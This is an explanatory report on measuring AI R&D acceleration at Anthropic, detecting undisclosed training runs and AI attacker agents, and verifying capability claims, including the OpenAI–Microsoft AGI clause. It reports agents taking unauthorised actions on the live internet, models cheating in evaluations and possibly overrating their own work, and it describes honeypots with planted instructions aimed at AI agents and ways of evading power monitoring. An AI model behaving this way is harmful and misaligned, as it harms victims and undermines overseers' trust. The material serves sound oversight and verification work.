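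This average covers 13 months and could hide a short burst of faster progress. Three months at five times a baseline of 8 points a year would add 10 points, well within a rise of 17. To apply the rule properly, evaluators would need the scores of the OpenAI models released in between, and ideally a baseline fitted to OpenAI's models alone.

The rule is also very lenient. A company could progress at four times its old rate for ten years without crossing the threshold. Anthropic's criterion is much stricter on pace. It defines doubling as making two years of baseline progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms together usually make a year's training nine times as effective, doubling the pace would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9). Mythos Preview's figure of 2.66 would exceed a twofold limit, although a few months of fast progress may not last.

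Anthropic changed the wording of its threshold in July 2026. As Cotra (2026) paraphrases it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold now compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. This helps prevent a false alarm when progress recovers from an unusually slow period. The criterion also requires that AI is plausibly responsible, which is much harder to check. Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress deserves a response whatever its cause, because cyber and biological risks would grow faster too. Their rule is meant to detect acceleration caused by AI, but the calculation doesn't test whether AI is the cause.

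### More than one thing can bend a curve

The combined trend across companies can accelerate even if no company speeds up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd explains that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of the total grows. A chart of the best models from all developers can similarly bend upward when a company that improves faster takes the lead. Measuring each company separately, as Anterola and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

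Within one company, faster progress could come from more computing power, more staff, better data or a new training method. The acceleration in 2024 coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Evaluators can check whether each of these inputs changed at the same time as the rate of progress. If spending on experiments doubled in the same quarter as the pace of progress did, AI assistance is not the obvious explanation.

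METR made the most detailed attempt at such an attribution inside Anthropic, between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It had access to internal benchmark scores, computing power figures and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Overall, METR estimated a roughly twofold acceleration on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

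Three unreleased models contributed to that figure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems.) He reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. These three estimates come from overlapping data and all lie within METR's interval, so the apparent steady climb may not be real.

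METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but that METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI use accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Since the measured pace was 1.9 times the old one, that would mean AI alone had raised it to about 1.7 times the old pace.

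*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) lists METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, and the 80% figure is very uncertain. Thomas points out in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimated pace also varies more with the choice of method than the confidence interval suggests.

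Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That may be true, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence behind it.

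### A rival explanation

In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation for Anthropic's bend. Nostalgebraist observes that the 2024 acceleration was in OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's didn't speed up until late 2025. Anthropic's rate of progress then suddenly doubled, about the same change as OpenAI's, with a roughly straight line before and after. Perhaps Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later. If AI assistance had added a second doubling, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as the original trend, and they aren't.

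If delayed reasoning training is the main cause, Anthropic's progress should follow a new straight line, steeper than the old one. If AI assistance is the main cause, the line should keep getting steeper as the assistants improve, and other developers with similar assistants should speed up again. Astra's score shows no second acceleration at OpenAI so far, which somewhat supports nostalgebraist's view, although OpenAI may also have stronger unreleased models. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. The disagreement is mostly about what has sustained the pace since then, and another year of scores should narrow it.

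A developer could test more directly whether its newest model is speeding up research by randomly assigning projects to teams with that model or an older one, then comparing how long the projects take. The experiment would slow some research, and project times don't measure a company's whole output, but the result would not depend on the choice of baseline year.

### Surveys and automation indices

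Staff surveys are a poor substitute for such a trial. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains don't speed up the company by the same amount. If the estimates were accurate, most of the individual gain would not have led to faster model development.

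In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey. It objected to the small sample and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Anthropic has also published an automation index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic had its own models rate the work, so a model that overrated its contribution would raise the index. Independent researchers could check for this bias by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing Claude's ratings.

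Even an accurate index would not measure the pace of research. Suppose Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before. Research would then go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). On the same assumptions, Claude would have to lead half of the work to double the pace. The real effect could be larger, because staff can spend the time they save on other research and Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration comes from this kind of assistance. The index is therefore more useful as an early sign of autonomous research than as an explanation of the current pace.

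### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe its models had reached the twofold threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thinks the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

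By early November Anthropic had moved closer to that position, stating in the filing for its stock-market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation and has not seen the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values well below and well above two, so the measured pace can't show whether the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's wording requires only that AI plausibly played a role, and METR's estimate of 80% easily meets that condition. Under the two-level reporting described earlier, a crossing is "not ruled out" but not "established". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands in relation to its policy.

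## Detecting systems and agents that have not been disclosed

METR could measure the pace of research at Anthropic because the company gave it access. When a developer or state keeps a project secret, evaluators have nothing to test and have to look for indirect evidence, such as electricity use or chip orders. An AI agent that breaks into other people's computers is a separate problem. Its model may be on sale to the public, but the victim still has to find out whether an AI system carried out the attack and, if so, which one.

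The forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a company whose AI had automated its research might hide its progress for fear that the government would take it over. It could do so in publicly known data centres, so investigators have to look for undeclared work in those as well as for unknown data centres.

### Traces of an undisclosed training run

Training a frontier model takes months on thousands of specialised chips, which need power, cooling and staff. All of these leave traces, but the traces also have innocent explanations.

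| Trace | What it can reveal | Innocent activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Who owns enough chips for a large training run | Buying chips to serve customers or to rent out |
| Electricity use | A large load that hardly changes between day and night | Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges, some factories |
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling equipment, generators and substations | Ordinary data centres, or hospitals and supermarkets if the site is small |
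| Network traffic | Regular, heavy exchange of data between sites that train one model together | Backups and copies of large databases |
| Hiring and staff movements | A team with the skills to build a frontier model | A product team or an academic project |
| Whistleblowers and other insiders | What the organisation is training, and why | Rumours, misunderstandings and grudges |

Chip purchases are a good place to start because a handful of manufacturers supply almost all the parts for advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough and very generous upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Even when the owner of the chips is known,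 the user may not be, because developers can rent them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that intelligence agencies search financial records for rentals and unusual hiring.

Epoch AI looks for AI data centres in news reports, company announcements and permits, then checks satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, so they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings they found with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

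Epoch AI's data center hub began with 13 large American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. In November 2025 it covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, 404 Media reported in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. More than half of the world's capacity may still be missing from the hub, mostly because nobody has looked closely enough rather than because anyone has hidden it.

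Epoch AI uses the number and size of a site's cooling fans to estimate how much electrical power its computing equipment can draw. It expects these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, but errors can be much larger. When its researchers mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also points out that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes its findings harder to repeat.

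Satellite detection works well only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need, and missed all four below that size. A fairly small building with 10,000 chips needs cooling towers that look out of place, but one with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

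Even a large site may escape detection if a state deliberately conceals it, and Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much, so a state might not need the public grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares underwater sites with ordinary industrial buildings. An underwater site would be hard to find once it was running, but satellites would probably detect its construction, and technicians would struggle to maintain it. An industrial building is much easier to equip in secret, though possibly easier to detect later. Analysts should keep old satellite images, which can still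 show a site's construction after a state has camouflaged it.

### Checking what a known site is doing

Investigators who know where a data centre is can put a meter on its power supply. During training, the chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that tracks this cycle even when the cycle speeds up or slows down. If the operator did not try to hide the training, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of training runs, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

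The most effective disguise tested was varying the amount of work in each cycle. This hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but in a small trial it required 93% more computing to reach the same result. The meter detects a rhythm, so large batches of work for an existing model, or a power controller that switches up and down, could also trigger it. All the power readings were simulated, and the method has not been tested in a real data centre with thousands of chips.

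Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how rival states could check each other's compliance with limits on AI. They propose six layers of verification:

- security features inside AI chips that record what the chips have run
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- external sensors, such as power meters
- protected channels for whistleblowers
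- interviews with staff
- states' own intelligence work

In principle, any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so using several would provide backup. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the three technical layers until researchers have solved a long list of problems. Those layers also cannot cover hidden sites without other measures, such as having inspectors follow every chip from the factory to a declared data centre. The three layers that depend on people could start much sooner.

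Large projects are hard to keep secret because many people know about them. Developers credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably leave out people such as construction workers. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. With a team of 50, it would be about 40%. A state would choose loyal people and watch them, so the actual chances could be far lower. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI systems may take over much of the work, leaving fewer people who could report a violation.

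Satellite images are classed as a supplement because a determined state can evade them. But evasion can increase the risk of exposure in other ways. Few companies know how to build an underwater data centre, for example, and hiring one creates more potential witnesses.

### Why computing power does not show capability

A complete map of the world's chips would show who could train a powerful model, but not who had done so. An owner might use the chips to run existing models for customers, or a long training run might fail. Developers with equal computing power can also get different results because one has better data or methods.

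The evidence is somewhat more useful for ruling a capability out. If training a model with a certain capability is known to require 100,000 chips for three months, a state with only 5,000 chips probably hasn't trained one in that time. It might still have stolen or downloaded one and be able to run it, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

This conclusion also weakens as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computing power needed for a capability falls threefold each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 11,000 in two years, close to the smallest facility that satellites can reliably find, and about 3,700 in three. Newer chips also do more work for the same electricity, so the building could be smaller still.

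Developers can hide a training run without making it any smaller by distributing it across several sites. In *Import AI 398*, Clark (2025) described a Google DeepMind method that lets distant data centres train one model together with about a hundredth of the usual data traffic. A developer could then split a 10,000-chip run between ten sites with unremarkable chillers, and the traffic between them would be much harder to notice. However, ten sites need more deliveries and technicians than one, so Baker and colleagues expect chip tracking and whistleblowers to remain useful.

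### How many traces are enough

Suppose 1% of suspected buildings contain a hidden training site. Unusually high power use occurs in 80% of those buildings and 8% of the others, and heavy cooling occurs at the same rates. Either sign alone has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability of a hidden site from 1% to about 9%.

The two traces tend to occur together because machines that use a lot of electricity also produce a lot of heat, whether they train AI or mine cryptocurrency. If the traces were independent, their ratios would multiply to 100 and the probability would be about 50%. Suppose instead that 76% of hidden sites and 4% of ordinary buildings have both traces. The combined ratio is then 76 ÷ 4, or 19, and the probability is only 16%. Finding the cooling equipment after the power reading roughly doubles the odds, rather than multiplying them by ten as it would if the traces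 were independent.

A third, independent trace with a ratio of 10, such as an unexplained delivery of AI chips, would raise the probability to about 66%. A fourth, perhaps a former employee's account, would raise it to 95%. With these figures, a confident finding needs evidence from at least three separate sources: the building, the supply of chips and the people involved. One authenticated internal document could raise the probability more than all the physical evidence. Investigators should check where each report came from, because a witness who has only read about the site in the news adds no new evidence.

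Repeated readings from one instrument can be correlated too. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, 13% of disguised training runs escaped detection for a whole day, because a run whose rhythm was hard to follow in one five-minute period was usually hard to follow in the next. If the day's 288 periods were independent, a run with a 73% chance of escaping detection in each one would almost certainly be caught within the day.

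A probability of 66% is too low to justify an accusation but high enough to justify asking questions. Baker and colleagues suggest that states respond to ambiguous evidence in steps. They could first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site, demand more intrusive checks there, and request a temporary pause before imposing any penalties.

### Decoys for AI attackers

A honeypot is a decoy computer set up to attract attackers. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, built one for the research group Palisade to find out whether AI agents were already attacking real systems. They placed deliberately vulnerable servers at ten internet addresses in several countries and gave some of them important-sounding names.

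Ordinary attack programs vastly outnumber AI agents, so the researchers used two tests to tell them apart. They hid messages to language models in the log-in screen, in files and in the output of common commands. One message asked the reader to enter a command that included the name of the first US president. Ordinary programs can't understand such a request, and people need several seconds to read it and type a reply. The AI agents the researchers had tried beforehand usually replied within 1.7 seconds. The researchers called a visitor that followed the message a "potential" agent, and one that also replied quickly a "confirmed" agent.

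By January 2025, after about three months, the servers had recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks and eight potential agents. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the project, reports that only one of the eight had passed both tests. Another often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspected it was a person playing along.

By December 2025, the counts on Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, had risen to 16,629,593 attack attempts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed agents. The 14 came from only seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers. With so few detections, the tests need an extremely low false-positive rate. If they wrongly flagged one ordinary attack in a million, they would produce about 17 false alarms, more than the 14 potential agents found.

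Potential agents accounted for about one in a million attempts throughout 2025, but AI attacks may still have become more common during the year. Developers have been training models to ignore instructions planted by strangers, so the first test probably misses more agents than it used to. The decoys also resembled ordinary servers, and an attacker with a specific, well-defended target would have had no reason to visit them.

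*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoys that work even if the agent ignores planted instructions. To get passwords or keys, the agent has to do something that helps identify it, such as naming its model or writing a short report. If it doesn't give a usable name, software compares its writing with samples from known models. On two of these decoys, the method picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time or more. Most of the correct identifications came from agents that named their own model. Writing style alone was right about half the time or less.

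Another decoy identifies the harness an agent is using. For example, it leaves passwords in a log. Some harnesses hide part of a password before passing it to the model, so an agent that tries to log in with the shortened version reveals which harness it is using. Combined with other clues, such as how long the agent waits for a slow reply, this identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

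These were laboratory attacks by known models, so accuracy against unknown attackers could be much lower. Agents can also learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite one that identified 97% of a set of honeypots when its instructions listed the signs to look for, compared with 19% without the list. Even a correct identification shows only which model and harness an attacker used, so investigators would still have to find out who was running them.

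### Detection lags in 2026

Three incidents give some idea of the detection lag, the time between an act and someone establishing that it happened. One involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another involved a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The third took place during AISI's own tests.

| Incident | When it happened | When others established it | Detection lag |
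|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 5 days from the start to disclosure, 9 to identifying the agents |
| AISI's cyber tests | 25–28 July | AISI had reported it by 5 August | At most 11 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI knew in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September | 44 to 74 days for OpenAI, 84 for the government |

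Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the July attack. According to OpenAI's August report, the company found four days later that its own agents had probably been responsible. Decoys that identify an attacker's model might shorten that gap, because the victim could then ask the right developer at once.

AISI examined its own tests and found 19 cases in 122 attempts in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. It reports these cases in a paper that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. AISI knew which models it was running and when, so it didn't have to identify the attacker.

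The Medicare case had the longest lag. OpenAI, the developer, found out in August, between 10 and 40 days before the government did, depending on the exact date. A legal deadline for telling victims could shorten that part of the delay. Shortening the earlier part, which lasted at least 44 days, would require better monitoring by OpenAI or the portal's operator.

Three cases are too few for a reliable average, and they include only incidents that somebody eventually discovered. An intrusion that began in June and is still unnoticed has a longer lag than any in the table. Developers could test their own monitoring more directly by planting harmless unauthorised actions in their agents' records and timing how long staff take to find them. The share that nobody finds within a set period would indicate how often real incidents go undiscovered.

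## Verifying a claim: who checks, with what access, and by what steps

When a developer announces that its model has reached a capability, it has usually chosen and run the tests itself, and it stands to gain from the result. Someone else should check the claim before a regulator or customer relies on it. The checker doesn't have to find the system first, as investigators do with a secret one.

### Six steps

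Suppose a developer claims that its model can do the work of an accountant. The verifier first freezes the system and the criterion by recording the exact versions of the model and harness, the permitted tools and the wording of the claim. Otherwise the developer could improve the system during the test, or either side could reinterpret "the work of an accountant" after seeing the scores. Freezing costs little money, but the developer has to keep an old version running for weeks, and the verdict will apply only to that version. A verifier who reaches the model over the internet can't see whether the developer has swapped it. As a rough check, the verifier can send the same prompts at the start and end of the test and compare the answers.

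Next, the verifier registers the analysis by giving a third party a dated plan that specifies the number of tasks and attempts, the pass mark, and how to treat runs that crash or involve cheating. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it treated cheating, so a verifier who chose the treatment after seeing the results could have picked the one that gave a preferred result. Picking the most favourable of several analyses causes false positives, just as picking the best of many runs does. Verifiers will meet problems they didn't foresee when writing the plan, so they should be free to add analyses as long as they label them as unplanned.

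The third step is to test the model on tasks it has never seen, which removes the effect of leaked answers and of practice on a familiar format. This is probably the most expensive step. If a system's true success rate is 90%, its score on 100 new tasks has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If each task takes accountants ten hours to write and check, 100 tasks would take 1,000 hours. The verifier may be able to use the tasks only once, because the developer's servers receive every question.

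A second team then repeats the test in a neutral harness, one the developer did not build for its own model. This can expose software faults, unintentional hints from the first team and a set-up tuned to the test. The repeat roughly doubles the cost of testing and can miss a real capability, because a model trained to work with its developer's tools may do badly without them. If the two scores differ, as they did when ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, the verifier should publish both.

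In the fifth step, people read transcripts to look for other explanations of the successes, such as an exploit or an answer found online. If they read 60 randomly chosen passing runs and find no cheating, the exact bound used earlier for null results limits the share of passing runs with detectable cheating to about 5%. Reading a long run can take hours. An AI system can help search the transcripts, but it may miss tricks that the tested model also fails to recognize as cheating.

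Finally, the verifier publishes a verdict, its level of confidence and the grounds for reversing the verdict. For example, it might say that it will withdraw its verdict on the accountant if a second set of new tasks gives a score below 80%. This guards against overstatement and against people citing a finding after it has been refuted. The verifier takes a risk in doing this, because it may have to admit a mistake in public and may not get access to the developer's next model.

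Verifiers with little money can afford to freeze the system, register a plan and state what would reverse their verdict. They should probably spend whatever remains on new tasks and on reading transcripts before paying for a second team, because a second team that uses leaked questions will repeat the first team's mistake.

### Grading the evidence for life on another planet

Astrobiologists have already tried to replace yes-or-no announcements with grades. In 2021 six NASA scientists, led by James Green, proposed the Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale in *Nature*. It has seven levels, and NASA compares it to the scale its engineers use to rate how ready a technology is for flight.

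The planet K2-18b, about 124 light years away, is a good test case. In April 2025 a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan at the University of Cambridge reported signs of dimethyl sulphide (DMS), a related gas, or both in its atmosphere. On Earth, nearly all DMS comes from living things, mostly plankton in the sea. The team had used the James Webb Space Telescope to measure which wavelengths of starlight the atmosphere absorbed. It reported a significance of three sigma, or about a 0.3% chance of such a strong signal arising by accident, and said it needed more observations to reach the usual standard of five sigma.

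Other astronomers soon reanalysed the data. Jake Taylor at Oxford tested whether the spectrum had any bumps, without assuming which gases might cause them, and found that a flat line fitted well. Luis Welbanks and colleagues compared many more candidate gases and found that many models without a biological gas fitted as well or better. Rafael Luque and colleagues combined the new data with earlier observations from two other instruments and found no statistically significant evidence for either gas. The Cambridge group then searched 650 possible molecules and reported that DMS was still among the most promising. Madhusudhan co-wrote a July 2025 study of new observations, which confirmed methane and carbon dioxide but not DMS.

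| CoLD level | What scientists must show | K2-18b after the reanalyses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They have detected a signal that life is known to produce | In dispute |
| 2 | The signal isn't contamination | Noise or data processing could still explain it |
| 3 | Life could produce the signal in that environment | Uncertain, since the planet may have no habitable ocean |
| 4 | Known non-biological sources are implausible there | Not shown; researchers have found DMS on a comet and made it in a laboratory without life |
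| 5 | A second, independent sign of life is present | None |
| 6 | New observations rule out explanations proposed after the announcement | Not done |
| 7 | Independent follow-up finds behaviour that the life hypothesis predicted | Not done |

Whether K2-18b reaches even the first level depends on how that level is worded. The Planetary Society's *Confidence of Life Detection scale* describes level 1 as detecting a "possible signal", which K2-18b meets. Quartz's *NASA scientists have created a new framework* describes it as finding a signal known to result from biological activity, and Taylor's flat line casts doubt on whether there is a signal. Under either wording, a headline about the strongest evidence yet for alien life would have read very differently with "level 1 of 7, disputed" beside it.

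The main statistical lesson is that "three sigma" compared the team's preferred gases with a limited set of alternatives. AI evaluators can also consider too few alternatives. A model that answers 18 of 20 four-option questions correctly is almost certainly not guessing, because someone guessing would score that well only about once in 600 million tries. But a model that had memorised the answers would easily get the same score, so the result is little help in telling memory from skill.

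Green and colleagues offered their scale only as a starting point, according to Gronstal, who writes for NASA's astrobiology programme. A community workshop then discussed standards of evidence in July 2021. The National Academies reviewed the workshop's report and concluded that it would be hard to get everyone to adopt any one scale, though they found the workshop's five guiding questions clear and valuable. A harsher critic, quoted in Cliffipedia's *Confidence of Life Detection Scale*, called the scale "inapt and easily abused" and doubted it would reduce sensational reporting. Abuse is a real risk, since someone may read level 3 of 7 as a 43% chance of life, although the levels are not probabilities. Debate about K2-18b also reached level 4 while level 1 was still unresolved.

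### A ladder for AI claims

The table below adapts the scale to AI. It is an illustration only, and no evaluator or government has adopted it.

| Level | What the evidence must show | For the accountant claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A named version met a written criterion in the developer's own test | The developer publishes the score and the conditions |
| 2 | Leaked answers and faulty scoring don't explain the result | The score holds on new tasks that accountants have checked |
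| 3 | The tasks require the claimed capability | Scores on the tasks predict performance in real accounting work |
| 4 | Cheating, human help, selection and a special harness are implausible explanations | A second team repeats the result and reads the transcripts |
| 5 | A different kind of evidence agrees | The system keeps a firm's books for three months |
| 6 | Objections raised after the announcement have failed when tested | Critics suggest harder cases, and the system handles them |
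| 7 | Outsiders confirm new predictions in ordinary use | Firms that had no part in the tests get similar results |

On this ladder, Anthropic's claim that Claude found the enzyme system with only high-level direction would be at level 1 at best until outsiders can see the prompts and logs. That level applies to the claim about Claude's independence, not to whether the enzymes exist.

A developer might reasonably add safeguards against a dangerous capability at level 1, while a court might want level 5 or 6 before enforcing a contract. A claim can also reach the levels out of order. For example, a firm might use the accountant for months before anyone tests for leaked answers. The verifier should then report a gap at level 2 instead of averaging the levels into one number.

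### The AGI clause

Grades are useful only if readers trust whoever assigns them. Between 2019 and 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft tried several ways to decide when AGI had arrived, with billions of dollars at stake.

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. To cover its costs, OpenAI (2019) planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. OpenAI described AGI in the announcement as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The contract, which became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, defined AGI differently. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract's definition nearly matches the one in OpenAI's charter, which refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable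 work. A system could meet that definition by being slightly better than average at most jobs, without being a world expert at anything.

A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a profit threshold to the test. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had the ability to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI was then losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. Even with a profit figure, somebody would still have had to judge whether the systems met the threshold, because "ability to generate" requires a forecast.

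VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's six-member board would decide when the company had attained AGI, which Microsoft's licences did not cover. Because declaring AGI could end or change Microsoft's rights, Fortune (2025) describes a declaration as possible leverage for OpenAI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

On 28 October 2025 the companies announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration OpenAI made. OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) published the same terms:

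- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, but it could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier.

The revenue share was reportedly about 20%, so the panel's verdict would have affected about $2 billion of every $10 billion that OpenAI earned. Yet the companies did not publish the panel's members or criteria. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* complained that the companies with the most at stake were still making the decision. By contrast, the bet between Marcus and Brundage had a public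 list of tasks, though at most $20,000 was at stake.

The panel could also act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. It might have stopped a false positive, which Microsoft feared because a declaration could free OpenAI from the payments. But it could not have addressed a missed detection or a company that preferred to stay quiet. A government copying the idea would need a panel that could open an inquiry itself.

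In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contract's definition of AGI and its process for deciding whether AGI had been achieved were unchanged. They amended the contract on 27 April. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a fixed total, and Microsoft's licence through 2032 is no longer exclusive. The announcements by OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) mention neither AGI nor the panel.

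Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, inferred from the new wording that the clause no longer applied. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) stated that the panel no longer existed and that OpenAI had no formal duty to announce AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed the main point in September, when he told reporters that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" (quoted in Tech Trenches, *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*). Some later articles are out of date and still describe the panel as the body that will judge an AGI claim. The panel existed on paper for six months, and OpenAI made no public declaration in that time for it to verify.

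The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that the immediate cause of the clause's end was OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud service, so difficulty with measurement may not have been the reason. Still, The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* makes a fair case that the clause was never workable, because its definition was as vague as the charter's. Even a panel of excellent experts would have had to write the criterion before applying it, and each company could have predicted which wording would suit it.

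### Who can check a claim now

Several kinds of verifier remain, though none has the authority to rule that a system is AGI.

| Verifier | Access | Independence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark owners | Usually the same model customers use, tested on private questions | Varies, as some take developers' money | Usually free to publish scores |
| METR | Sometimes unreleased models, internal data and staff | Non-profit, but needs developers' cooperation | Developers have approved or redacted reports |
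| Government institutes | Models before release, by agreement | Separate from the company, but open to political pressure | Partial; some findings stay confidential |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially the company's daily work | Depends on who appoints and pays them | Depends on their terms |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The company's internal controls | External, but under a voluntary accord | Depends on their terms |
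| State regulators | Mainly documents that the law makes developers publish or file | Legal authority over the company | Developers publish much of the material themselves |
| European Commission | Can demand information and test a model on the EU market | Public authority with power to fine | Must protect trade secrets |

Benchmark owners can usually publish a low score without asking anyone, which makes them useful despite their limited access. However, funding from an AI developer can compromise their independence. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI created, and had access to most of the questions and solutions. Epoch AI kept some back for its own tests. Many outsiders learned about OpenAI's funding and access only after it had announced a high score.

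METR can see far more, but developers set the conditions. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post about GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's report on the company.

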